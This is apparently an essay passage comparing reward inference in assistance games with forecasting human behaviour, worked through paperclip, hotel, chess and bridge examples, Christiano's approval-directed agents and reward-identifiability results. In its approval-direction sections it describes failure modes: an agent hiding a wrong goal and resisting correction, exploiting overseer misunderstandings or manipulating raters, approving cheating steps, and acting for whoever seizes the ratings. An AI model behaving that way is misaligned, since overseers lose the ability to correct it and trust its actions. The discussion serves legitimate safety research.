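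The robot starts with a uniform prior and watches her make three paperclips and one staple. Its posterior is proportional to θ³(1 − θ), which has a mean of 2/3. Under the stipulation, that mean is also the robot's probability that her next item will be a paperclip.

The robot could have reached the same forecast without θ. Suppose it treats the order of her picks as irrelevant and, for a run of any length, considers every possible number of paperclips equally likely. Poirier attributes this second assumption to Bayes himself, and it is equivalent to the uniform prior. Four picks can contain anything from zero to four paperclips, so exactly three has probability 1/5. The staple could have come in any of four positions, so the order the robot saw had probability 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. If her next item is a paperclip, the run will contain four paperclips out of five, and by the same reasoning that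 run has probability 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30. The forecast is the ratio of the two:

(1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 2/3.

We can also replace the reward with the number of items in the robot's batch that match her next pick. If the robot makes 90 paperclips, it expects 90 × 2/3 = 60 matches. If it makes 90 staples, it expects 30, and a mixed batch contains 50 whichever she picks. These numbers equal the expected rewards of the three batches. The robot can therefore follow the rule "make 90 paperclips if the probability that she picks a paperclip next is above 5/9", which doesn't mention θ or reward. It makes the same batch as before, so within this game only the interpretation changes.

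### How much depends on the link

All of this assumes that she picks paperclips with probability θ. Suppose instead that she keeps misreading the labels on her machine, so that she makes a paperclip with probability 1 − θ. After the same four picks, the robot still gives her a 2/3 chance of making a paperclip next, but the mean of θ is now 1/3, so the robot should make 90 staples. The forecast of her picks is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal the mix-up, though her later complaints might.

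The Boltzmann formula gives a less drastic example. If she is Boltzmann-rational and chooses between one paperclip and one staple,

P(paperclip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2θ − 1))).

Suppose the robot has watched her long enough to be sure that she picks a paperclip 2/3 of the time in the long run. If β is 1, so that her choices are quite unreliable, she has a strong preference for paperclips, with θ at about 0.85. If β is 10, she hardly cares which she gets, with θ at about 0.53. The robot should make 90 paperclips in the first case and a mixed batch in the second, and the better option changes at a β of about 6.2. A forecast of how often she will pick a paperclip therefore doesn't give the robot enough information to help her.

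With this formula, the forecast of the next pick isn't enough even when β is known. Take β to be 10 again and compare two robots:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about θ | 1/2 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 | certainly 0.535 |
| Chance that her next pick is a paperclip | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that her next ten picks are all paperclips | 33% | 2% |
| Mean of θ | 0.67 | 0.535 |
| Best batch | 90 paperclips | 50 of each |

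The robots agree about her next pick but disagree about what to make. The translation still works because they also disagree about longer runs of picks. The posterior corresponds to a forecast of her long-run frequency, and a robot that keeps that whole forecast and knows β can work out the mean of θ from it. The translation therefore needs more than one number. It also needs β, which is part of the link between reward and choice, and the record of her choices in this simple game can't supply that link.

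### Translating a correction

Approvals and refusals are responses too. In the hotel example, Rob's belief about the booking's value is spread evenly from −40 to 60, so he sees a 60 percent chance that it is good for Alice. If Alice approves exactly the bookings that are good for her, he is also forecasting a 60 percent chance that she will approve this one, and anyone can check that forecast by asking her.

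The value of asking first was 0.6 × 30 = 18. The 30 is harder to express as a forecast of Alice's responses, because it is the average worth of the hotel to her when she approves, and a yes alone doesn't reveal how much the hotel is worth to her. One way to recover it is to imagine asking Alice whether she would still say yes if the booking came with surcharges of various sizes, each measured by how much it would lower her utility. Rob's forecast of a yes is then 60 percent with no surcharge, 40 percent with a surcharge of 20, 20 percent with a surcharge of 40, and zero at 60. On a graph, these forecasts form a triangle 60 wide and 0.6 high, and its area is 18, the value of asking first.

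Rob can value booking without asking in a similar way, but he also needs to forecast how likely Alice is to refuse at each discount. That probability starts at 40 percent and falls to zero at a discount of 40, forming a triangle with an area of 8. Subtracting 8 from 18 gives 10, the value of booking at once. Rob can therefore compare his options using only forecasts of yes and no, and he still asks first.

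This success requires a long list of questions that nobody is going to ask Alice. Geisser liked forecasts because they can be checked against what happens, but most forecasts of her answers never will be. The surcharges also have to be in units of her utility. If Rob thinks in money, he must know how much losing a given sum would bother her, which is another link like the one β provided.

Rob also has to be clear about which event he is forecasting. Neth points out that Rob may hear Alice over a noisy channel and mistake a yes for a no, or the reverse. If he mishears each answer a tenth of the time, he should give a 60 percent chance that she says yes and a 58 percent chance that he hears yes.

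### An assistant that predicts the plan and the builder

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built, gives some idea of how much an assistant can do by predicting. Its neural network predicts θ and the person's next action, suggests moves for the assistant, and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. It predicts θ as a set of probabilities for the type of block at every location in the finished house. To choose a move, the assistant searches through possible futures, predicting how the person would respond and scoring the results against the predicted house.

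In this game, the two readings are hard to tell apart because the predicted plan is both a belief about a hidden reward and a forecast of what the house will look like if the person gets what she wants. Yet the search needs to predict the reward as well as her next actions. If the assistant knew only what she would do next, it could anticipate her but could not score its own moves.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that came close to pure behaviour prediction. They trained a network on 10,000 simulated building sessions, with the plan removed, to predict the builder's next action from what had happened so far. As an assistant, it took the predicted action when it was confident and otherwise did nothing, much like an autocomplete tool for programmers. It built about 2 percent of the house and cut the simulated builder's work from 245 actions to 240. Further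 training on recordings of an expert human assistant barely helped. AssistanceZero built 26 percent and cut the work to 179 actions. The comparison shows that predicting someone's next action and taking it for her is a poor way to help, but it doesn't isolate the value of predicting θ, because AssistanceZero also learned by practising with the simulated builder, while the other two assistants only imitated.

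AssistanceZero also needed a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight. Two were reinforcement learning agents that pursued the reward. Others imitated recordings of five real people, and the rest, built with a method called piKL, combined imitation with planning towards the goal. The table shows four of the eight. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between the simulated person's predicted actions and those of real people building alone, so lower is better.

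| Simulated person | Prediction error | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The agents that simply pursued the reward were far too good at building to predict real people well, which suggests that a reward alone may be a poor basis for forecasting behaviour. As with the two robots above, accurate forecasts of the next step did not guarantee accurate forecasts of the long run. Pure imitation predicted the next action best, but its small errors accumulated, and after ten minutes it had built about half as much as a real person. The piKL models were slightly worse at predicting single actions but much closer to real people over a whole session, and they seemed to produce the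 best assistants.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real people, who each built the same house several times. The participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on expert recordings and 4.0 for an expert human.

### Forecasting which suggestions a person will take

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, study an assistant that knows the task and its rewards and is uncertain only about the user's behaviour. It can only make suggestions, which the user accepts with some probability α. Otherwise she does what she would have done without them. The assistant has to learn both α and her own habits.

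They show with a small example that the best plan for the task can be bad advice. A user first chooses left or right. Left ends the game with 0.5 points. Right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 point and left loses 1. Left to herself, she takes the 0.5, and if she ever reached the second choice, she would pick at random. The ideal plan is to go right twice. If the assistant keeps suggesting that, her expected score is

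(1 − α)/2 + α²,

because she earns the full point only if she accepts both times, and a random second choice is worth nothing on average. This beats 0.5 only when α is above one half. If she accepts a quarter of suggestions, the advice lowers her score to about 0.44, since it sometimes lures her to the second choice and then fails to guide her through it. An assistant that forecast this would suggest going left.

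Their method starts with a probability distribution over α and the user's habits. After each of her actions, it applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood

P(action) = α × [1 if the action matches the suggestion, 0 otherwise] + (1 − α) × P(she would have done it anyway).

The assistant then draws several possible users from the updated distribution, works out the best suggestion for each, and picks one of those suggestions at random. Unlike the paperclip robot, it never has to infer what is good for the user from her behaviour, because the designers have already specified the reward. Its posterior can therefore be purely a forecasting device without any further stipulation.

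Dieckow and Murena tested the method only on simulated users, who crossed a grid towards a target. Certain landmarks attracted or repelled the users and could divert them. When the assistant already knew the users' habits, allowing for them earned higher and steadier scores than suggesting the ideal route, especially when users accepted few suggestions. Errors in the assumed acceptance rate did the most harm when the assistant greatly overestimated it. An assistant that had to learn the habits of a user who accepted at most 30 percent of suggestions clearly beat the ideal-route assistant on a map with strongly repellent zones, and did as well as one that knew those habits from the start. With a user who moved at random, the learning assistant did about as well as the ideal-route assistant.

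In most of these tests, α stayed constant. In another test, the user became less willing to accept suggestions as the session went on, and the assistant could stay silent. The assistant saved its suggestions for where they mattered most.

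## The view that the agent should act on predicted approval

The idea of an approval-directed agent comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who set it out in *Approval directed agents* (2014). He calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur, and Arthur chooses each action in two steps:

1. Estimate the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length.
2. Take the action with the highest expected rating.

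Hugh rates actions, not the futures that follow from them. Most of his ratings are hypothetical because Arthur only predicts what Hugh would say, so Hugh can oversee many agents while doing other things.

Collecting real ratings would be too slow. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, points out that one person going about the day considers several plans a second. He thinks a useful amount of work from advanced AI would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations.

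Christiano later grouped this design with two others as "act-based agents" in an essay on Arbital. The others are imitation learners, which take the action their user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action their user would prefer. All three depend on what the user would want done now, after thinking about it. A post titled *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network's quick suggestions with a long search. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move the network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it settles on after the search.

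### Where the ratings come from

Christiano did not know how an advanced AI would work inside, so he imagined a black box that makes good predictions and asked how a programmer could use it to predict Hugh's ratings. He considered three kinds of box, starting with the easiest to use.

In the easiest case, the box answers questions in ordinary language and gives probabilities. Arthur asks it how good Hugh would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur repeats the question for every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A programmer who wants a wiser overseer than Hugh only has to rewrite the question.

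A less convenient box handles only exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", so Hugh's considered approval has to be a fully specified computation. Christiano had attempted such a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), using a person's judgement on reflection to specify a goal precisely. He didn't think this solved the problem of controlling an AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He remained hesitant about such definitions, though he found it promising that they got anywhere at all.

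The hardest box to use learns only from labelled examples, so the ratings Hugh enters have to define approval. Write *r*(*T*, *a*) for the rating of action *a* at step *T*. Arthur then repeats this cycle:

1. Take the action with the highest expected *r*(*T*, *a*).
2. Record what the sensors show next.
3. If Hugh enters a rating, which can be for any action at any step, add it to the data. He can rate actions that Arthur did not take.
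4. Update all predictions.

If Arthur is clever enough, it eventually learns that *r*(*T*, *a*) means whatever Hugh will later enter for that action. It therefore chooses the action that maximises its forecast of Hugh's entry, which Hugh may never make.

Hugh's later ratings may depend on what Arthur does now, so Arthur also has to predict its own behaviour. Suppose it can sort Hugh's email by date or by sender, and Hugh will rate both options in a month. By then he will be used to whichever he has had, and will give it 0.8 and the other 0.5. If Arthur thinks it will sort by sender with probability *p*, the expected ratings are

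by sender: 0.8*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.3*p*

by date: 0.5*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.3*p*.

Sorting by sender has the higher expected rating when *p* is above one half. Arthur sorts by sender or by date, whichever it expects to do, so either forecast comes true. Hugh's tastes don't determine which forecast Arthur starts with.

Christiano describes a more worrying version. If Arthur expects someone other than Hugh to gain access to the ratings, it may immediately start acting on the ratings it expects that person to give, and this change in behaviour could itself give that person access. Christiano would not use this design where the stakes are high.

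Learning from examples can be an ordinary way to program small decisions. Christiano once wrote a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases "method A" or "method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The program could then have prompted him for more labels when the model's predictions were uncertain.

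### The weaker of the two sets the limit

Arthur takes an action only if the action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move that Hugh would still call a blunder after hours of thought, it plays something else. Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur performs, and looks for ways to make the hypothetical Hugh stronger. Hugh can take far longer over a decision than would be worthwhile in practice, and he can have computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate smaller steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines to explore as well as the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices, each backed by hours of hypothetical thought, it could play much better than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

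Rating actions also requires less knowledge than rating futures. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considered defining the value of a whole possible world as how good he would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. This could require more wisdom than anyone has, since a world may contain billions of years of history. *Abstract approval-direction*, another of his essays, illustrates the contrast with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose Arthur's evidence makes box A 70 percent likely to contain it. Hugh can rate the choices without finding out where the diamond is. If he considers the same evidence for at least as long as Arthur does, he will rate box A higher, and predicting his rating is as useful to Arthur as predicting where the diamond is.

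This works only if Hugh can understand Arthur's evidence. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski asks how an approval-directed agent could compete with agents that plan ahead. Byrnes develops the point with the example of an AI that is trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology and has an idea involving made-up plasma physics. A learned copy of today's Hugh couldn't understand the terms or judge whether the plan is good. Christiano hopes to increase the abilities of agent and overseer together. His best-known method, iterated distillation and amplification, has people work with AI assistants and then trains new assistants to imitate the combination. Byrnes doesn't expect this method to work very well, but he thinks the basic idea of approval-direction may be viable without it.

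### Rating a dangerous bridge

Even an overseer who knows more than the agent can lead it into danger by rating on the wrong scale. In Christiano's example, the agent, Arthur, has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing is the best action unless the bridge is about to collapse, so crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has an expected rating of 0.01. Arthur therefore drives across, and would do so even if the chance of collapse were 49 percent.

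Christiano suggests two remedies and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate each choice by what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing without knowing the bridge is safe earns a bad rating even if the bridge holds. He can also scale the ratings to how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose the alternative is a detour, and a collapse would be a thousand times as bad as the delay. If a safe crossing gets 1 and a collapse gets 0, the detour should get 0.999.

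| How Hugh rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the alternative | Arthur's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | 0.99 | 0.01 | Cross |
| In proportion to the size of the loss | 0.99 | 0.999 | Detour |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows | 0 | 1 | Detour |

If Hugh's ratings are proportional to the loss, Arthur takes the detour whenever the delay is less than a hundredth as bad as a collapse. Hugh has to be precise, because if he carelessly gives the detour 0.98, Arthur drives onto the bridge.

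These ratings contain the same information about magnitudes as a reward function. In the hotel example, Rob had to imagine asking Alice about surcharges to find out how much the booking was worth to her. Here Hugh puts the magnitudes into his ratings himself. Somebody still has to weigh a small delay against a collapsed bridge, and under approval-direction the overseer does it.

Hugh can also use ratings to teach Arthur to check with him. Christiano recommends that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the best rating to consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. An agent that has learned to check will also ask when it is mistaken about what Hugh wants. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, stopped deferring to a fallible person once it was confident enough.

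### Gentle failures and few commitments

Christiano's main argument for safety is that mistakes in setting up an agent that acts on predicted approval tend to do limited harm. If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent, Arthur, behaves carelessly too, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. Christiano's essay on act-based agents compares the right interpretation of a user's preferences to a point in the middle of a huge crater of good-enough ones. Under almost any interpretation in the crater, the agent should ask the user what to do and should not manipulate or kill her, and asking gradually brings it closer to the centre.

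One exception is an agent whose programmers accidentally specified the wrong overseer. If this overseer is rational and has aims of its own, it will approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice and fix the bug. Christiano thinks such an overseer is unlikely, since a faulty description of Hugh probably won't describe some other equally intelligent person.

The design also leaves many decisions open. A goal-directed AI might be stuck with a bad prior or a bad way of handling infinite quantities, but an approval-directed one can change its own reasoning, or even its overseer, if Hugh would approve of the change. Whether it stays approval-directed therefore also depends on him. This makes the AI easy to correct, but if Hugh chose a bad replacement for himself, that choice could affect every later rating.

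Christiano also says that the programmer doesn't have to commit to a decision theory, but this depends on what Hugh sees. Oesterheld (2019) examines this question in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, using Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, so it recommends taking only the closed box, which is worth $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes and the open box always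 adds $1,000.

Oesterheld assumes that the overseer scores the agent by expected utility. If she bases the score only on the agent's action, her decision theory determines how the agent behaves. If she sees how much money the agent made, its own decision theory determines its behavior. Oesterheld notes that Christiano considers it crucial that the overseer look only at the action, so in Christiano's version the decision theory comes from the overseer, Hugh. The programmer doesn't have to choose one, but the agent, Arthur, inherits Hugh's mistakes.

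### Approving the steps inside the agent

Arthur has to do a lot of thinking to predict Hugh's ratings, and that thinking might itself be directed at a goal, such as making an accurate prediction. Christiano's answer is that Arthur can also choose its internal steps by approval, running a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. Arthur can't choose every step this way, because predicting a rating involves moving data between registers, and it would never finish if each move required its own prediction of Hugh's approval. At that level the program just follows its instructions, as a goal-directed program also does.

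Christiano sees a further benefit in applying approval to Arthur's internal steps. Hugh may mistakenly rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them. If Arthur searches only for the highest rating, it may find those actions. If Arthur's reasoning also needed Hugh's approval, Arthur would not search for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh wouldn't approve of that search.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, he compares two ways to organise the agent's internal decisions. Each decision could aim at a high rating for the final action, or each could have its own approval function. He prefers separate functions where practical but thinks the first, simpler arrangement would also be acceptable, because a flaw in the internal reasoning can't easily lead to a bad action if bad actions still get low ratings. This relies on Hugh recognising bad actions.

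In 2014, Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build a capable agent without goal-directed parts. He thought a search that judged candidate agents only by their behaviour probably could not produce an approval-directed agent, because one that scored well on approval in tests might be pursuing something else. He later came to think that ordinary neural-network training could probably produce one.

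Byrnes sees something similar in human pride. Suppose Alex is proud of being honest and admires someone who prizes honesty. Alex might be able to trick this person into thinking well of him, but the plan seems shameful even as he considers it, because he imagines how the person would judge it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that an imagined overseer can help evaluate plans inside a generally intelligent mind. He says he doesn't know whether this can lead to a safe AI.

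### Specifying "considered at length"

The rule depends on what Hugh would say if he considered an action at length, and someone has to specify what that means. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, doubts that this is any easier than specifying a reward. The agent needs to start with a model of Hugh as he is now, and it needs an account of which changes in his opinions count as reflection rather than error.

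Christiano agrees that "the user" and "reflection" are both hard to define, and that long reflection could change Hugh in strange ways. For example, Hugh might become convinced that he is living in a simulation and stop caring about the real world. Christiano therefore prefers a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict and leaves less room for odd conclusions. A system trained on examples would not need a theory of reflection, but the overseers would actually have to do the reflecting. Christiano imagines them working with existing AI systems for perhaps a week at a time, and leaves open whether they would learn enough to judge the agent's decisions.

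Even after a short reflection, Hugh might rate an action differently depending on whether he spent three hours alone or with a persuasive colleague. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith discusses a related view in ethics, that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He doubts that this view can supply a uniquely authoritative standard unless some strong empirical assumptions hold. Arthur doesn't always need such a standard, because if all the plausible versions of Hugh would reject an action, Arthur can reject it without deciding which version is the right one. If they disagree, what Arthur does depends on the procedure the designer chose.

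### Predictors that generalise badly

Demski also asks how anyone can trust the learned model of the overseer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, warned Christiano that a predictor of human approval might learn that people approve of actions that maximise expected utility, but with a slightly wrong idea of utility or probability. In a new situation, following that rule might mean killing the users or doing something else irreversible.

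In a comment on his act-based essay, Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of. People have already discussed such mistakes and said they oppose irreversible actions taken without asking. A predictor only has to learn that people probably won't approve of an action they call a catastrophic mistake. In an unfamiliar case it doesn't need the right answer, as long as it recognises that it is unsure and asks.

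Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, argued that the crater picture holds for actions like those people normally take but may fail for an agent that searches for the best-rated one. For example, suppose 1,000 possible actions all deserve a rating of 0.5, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest predicted rating will be about 0.82 on average, so Arthur will systematically choose actions that the predictor has overrated. This does no harm here because the actions are equally good, but if the predictor makes its biggest errors on strange and drastic actions, the search will tend to favour those.

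Tests on current systems may not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that simple systems might fail in ways that Christiano would expect better predictors to fix. A simple system might also succeed only because its test problems resembled its training problems. Yudkowsky worried that nobody would find out who was right until the stakes were critical.

### Approval of things the overseer misunderstands

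A perfect forecast of Hugh's rating is no help if the rating is wrong. *MONA* (2025), which describes a training method based on an overseer's approval, includes a case where the overseer approves a step towards cheating without understanding its purpose. Christiano writes in *Abstract approval-direction* that a system trained on people's ratings may learn to propose actions that distort the raters' judgement as soon as they read the proposal. Some researchers consider this fatal to the approach.

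Christiano's remedies are to make Hugh better informed and to keep Arthur's reasoning understandable to him. *MONA* also describes a very cautious way to rate steps, in which the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves only of steps that would help her do so. This protects her from plans she can't follow, but the agent can do little that she couldn't have planned herself.

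### A different quantity to maximise

Approval-direction can recommend a different action from an assistance game even when the agent's forecasts are accurate. Suppose an agent, Arthur, is playing chess for Hugh and knows that Hugh wants to win. Arthur estimates that a queen sacrifice has an 80 percent chance of winning and a quiet move 60 percent, but predicts that Hugh, after hours of thought, would rate the sacrifice 0.3 and the quiet move 0.6. Approval-direction then recommends the quiet move, while an assistance game recommends the sacrifice.

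On the literal reading, Arthur's posterior says that Hugh values winning, and Arthur plays the sacrifice. On the predictive reading, the same posterior is a forecast that Hugh would choose a won game over a lost one, and Arthur still plays the sacrifice. An approval-directed Arthur plays the quiet move. The two rules are:

- assistance game: choose the action *a* with the highest E[reward | *a*];
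- approval-direction: choose the action *a* with the highest E[Hugh's rating of *a*].

The predictive reading keeps the first rule and changes only what the posterior means, whereas approval-direction changes what the agent maximises. The two rules are guaranteed to rank actions the same way only if Hugh would always give a higher rating to the action with the higher expected reward, given everything Arthur knows. The predictive reading doesn't require this demanding assumption about Hugh's judgement.

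## Whether forecasts contain everything the reward posterior is used for

The translation of the paperclip game into forecasts relied on a person who picks a paperclip with probability θ, so that her picks reveal how strongly she prefers them. Suppose instead that she always makes whichever pair of items is best for her. If θ is 0.51, she makes two paperclips, because they are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If θ is 0.99, she also makes two paperclips. The robot's forecasts are the same in both cases, however far ahead it looks, but its best batch is different:

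| θ | She makes | Worth of 90 paperclips | Worth of 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | two paperclips | 45.9 | 50 |
| 0.99 | two paperclips | 89.1 | 50 |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because she is certain to pick two paperclips under both values of θ, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the robot considers only these two values, it makes 90 paperclips whenever its prior probability for 0.99 is above about 9.5 percent. A robot that starts at 5 percent and another that starts at 20 percent can watch her for a year, agree on every forecast of her picks, and still make different batches.

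On the literal reading, these two robots disagree about a fact that her picks happen not to reveal. But if a posterior is only shorthand for forecasts of her picks, the robots believe the same thing and have no reason to act differently. Someone who holds the predictive reading therefore has to find other responses on which the robots' forecasts differ, or accept that the posterior does something besides forecasting.

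### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

People's choices can reveal more about their preferences when they make mistakes. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1, she makes two paperclips 34 percent of the time when θ is 0.51 and 66 percent of the time when it is 0.99, so a long record distinguishes the two values of θ. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, explain that under the Boltzmann formula, the frequency of errors depends on how much better one option is than another. That frequency therefore reveals the size of the difference, while error-free choices reveal only the ranking. The paper adds that this relies very heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the difference.

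Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people whose attention varies from one comparison to the next. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B),

where the default covers habits such as picking whatever comes first. Without a default, attention plays the part of β, so someone who picks a paperclip over a staple 52 percent of the time may be nearly indifferent or hardly looking. Once defaults are allowed too, Xing proves that any reward whatever can fit any set of comparison frequencies, so collecting more comparisons doesn't settle the matter.

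Xing's results also give the predictive reading some support, because a reward can hold less information than the forecasts. If a single number measured the quality of each answer, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log-odds of A over C. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found departures from this rule that were too large to be sampling noise. Fitting a single reward to such data can rank items wrongly. In one of Xing's examples, people favour the better item in every pair drawn from A, B and C, but they notice B's advantage over C most clearly. The standard method then ranks B above A, although A is the best.

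The most general result is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper describes a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. It assumes that the robot can already predict her behaviour perfectly in every situation. Even then, every reward is still possible, because for each one some planner would produce exactly this behaviour. For example, a rational planner with reward R behaves just like an anti-rational planner with reward −R. In the paperclip game, someone with θ at 0.8 who always makes the best pair can't be distinguished from someone with θ at 0.2 who always makes the worst. A batch of 90 paperclips is worth 72 to the first and 18 to the second.

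Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description. Some absurd explanations are also among the shortest possible, such as that whatever she does is exactly what she wants. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number will shift her bid for chocolate and why it shifts her bid for wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim from examples but don't prove it.

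### When the hidden differences matter

Some differences between rewards, such as adding 10 to the worth of every batch, never affect what the robot should do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much freedom of this kind remains when a person plans ahead and chooses in a Boltzmann-like way. Suppose there are 10 states with 3 possible actions in each. The person's reward then consists of 30 numbers, but her behaviour supplies only 20, because the frequencies of the three actions in a state must add up to one. The other 10, one for each state, can be anything. They measure how good it is to be in that state in the long run, so her behaviour doesn't determine how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes later.

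Skalse and colleagues found that this kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless if the robot only has to find the best plan in the same environment. A predictivist can welcome that result, since it suggests that the extra detail in a reward was never real information. But the ambiguity matters when the environment changes. For example, a café sells a surprise drink that is tea or coffee with equal probability, and a customer's choices reveal that it is worth exactly 5 more to her than water. Coffee might be worth 10 more than water and tea no more than water, or the reverse. This makes no difference as long as the café decides by tossing a coin. But a robot that can order either drink for her has to choose between them, and her choices don't show which she prefers. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on how an action turns out, then wherever the probabilities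 of the outcomes change, the old behaviour leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained.

Evidence from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. The result assumes that the reward stays the same and that the robot knows how the person errs.

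Economists face the same problem when a government considers a policy it has never tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, so past sales are weak evidence of what a lower tax would do. A team of economists inferred car buyers' preferences from their choices under the high tax and used them to simulate other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions. A government could check the sales and revenue forecasts by changing the tax. Whether most citizens would be better off depends on the inferred preferences, and Rawat and Rust say that models that only summarise behaviour can't assess it.

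A reward can predict a person's choices perfectly and still lead an assistant to act very badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health. The paper then analyses a small model in which an agent must pass through an unpleasant state, worth −1, to reach a very good one. Afterwards it spends a long time in a neutral state before it gets another chance. When a person compares short stretches of behaviour, she favours the unpleasant state over the neutral one because of where it leads. The standard learning method therefore gives the unpleasant state a higher reward, as if she enjoyed it. This learned reward predicts her comparisons exactly,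 but an agent that maximises it stays in the unpleasant state forever, which is the worst policy available.

### A condition for a full translation

Skalse and colleagues count data as sufficient for a given use if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same answer for that use. The predictive reading needs a stricter test, because a posterior spreads its probability over many rewards. Robots A and B, from the earlier comparison of forecasts, show why. With β known, each θ gives a different chance that the person's next pick is a paperclip, so that chance passes Skalse and colleagues' test. Yet both robots put the chance at 2/3 and still made different batches, because one was unsure of θ and the other was not.

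We can extend the test to beliefs. Suppose we have a list of responses, each a single choice or a sequence of choices. The list allows a full translation if any two beliefs that give the same forecast for every response on it also give the same expected difference in reward between each pair of the agent's options.

When there are finitely many possible values of θ, this has a simple mathematical form. Write D(θ) for the amount by which one option beats another for a person with that θ, and P(y | θ) for the chance that she gives response y. The condition holds exactly when there are fixed weights *w* such that, for every θ,

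D(θ) = *w*₀ + *w*₁P(y₁ | θ) + … + *w*ₖP(yₖ | θ).

If such weights exist, averaging both sides over the agent's belief turns each P(y | θ) into a forecast, so the expected difference is a weighted sum of forecasts. If they don't exist, it follows from linear algebra that two beliefs can give all the same forecasts but different expected differences.

In the paperclip game, 90 paperclips are worth 90θ − 50 more than 50 of each. When the person picks a paperclip with probability θ, this difference is 90 times the forecast probability that her next pick is a paperclip, minus 50, so the condition holds with a single response. When she is Boltzmann-rational and β is known, a forecast of one pick is not enough, but forecasts of long runs of picks can approximate the difference as closely as we like. When she always makes the best pair, P(two paperclips | θ) is 0 when θ is below one half and 1 when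 it is above. No weighting of this step function gives the sloping line 90θ − 50, so the translation fails.

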